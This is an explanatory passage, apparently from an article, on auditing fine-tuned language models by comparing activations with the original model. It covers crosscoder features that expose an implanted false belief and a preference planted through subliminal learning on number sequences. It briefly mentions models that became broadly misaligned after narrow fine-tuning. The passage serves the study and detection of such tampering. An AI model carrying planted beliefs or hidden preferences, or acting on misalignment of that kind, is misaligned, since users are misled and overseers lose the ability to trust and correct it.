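Here x_A and x_B are the activations of the original and the fine-tuned model at the same position. Fine-tuning affected activations even when its subject did not come up, so d was not close to zero on unrelated text. Adding this d to the model's activations as it wrote made it produce text that resembled the fine-tuning data. An investigator could therefore learn the subject of the data without having seen any of it.

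Kassem and colleagues found similar traces with their crosscoder. In a model with an implanted false belief about abortion, the tokens that most activated one feature included "Kansas", "vote" and "turnout". Another model had acquired a preference by training only on sequences of numbers, which researchers call subliminal learning. One of its features responded to both cats and numbers, and another to numbers alone.

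Kassem and colleagues also added the features to the original model to see whether the behavior was already latent in it. Earlier research on models that became broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning had found directions that control the misalignment in both the original and the fine-tuned model. In such a case, the fine-tuning data made an existing behavior easier to trigger, so it would be wrong to say that the model learned the behavior from the data.

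Models like these may not be representative of fine-tuned models in general. Researchers often train them on a lot of text about one subject, and Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces result from overfitting. When they mixed ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data, the traces largely disappeared. A company that trains a chat model uses many kinds of text, so the same method might find nothing even if some of that text had an important effect. The objection also applies to other methods tested on narrowly fine-tuned models, including Kassem and colleagues' crosscoder. A fairer test would mix text about one unusual subject into a large, varied fine-tuning dataset, then compare the resulting model with one fine-tuned for equally long on the same data without that subject.
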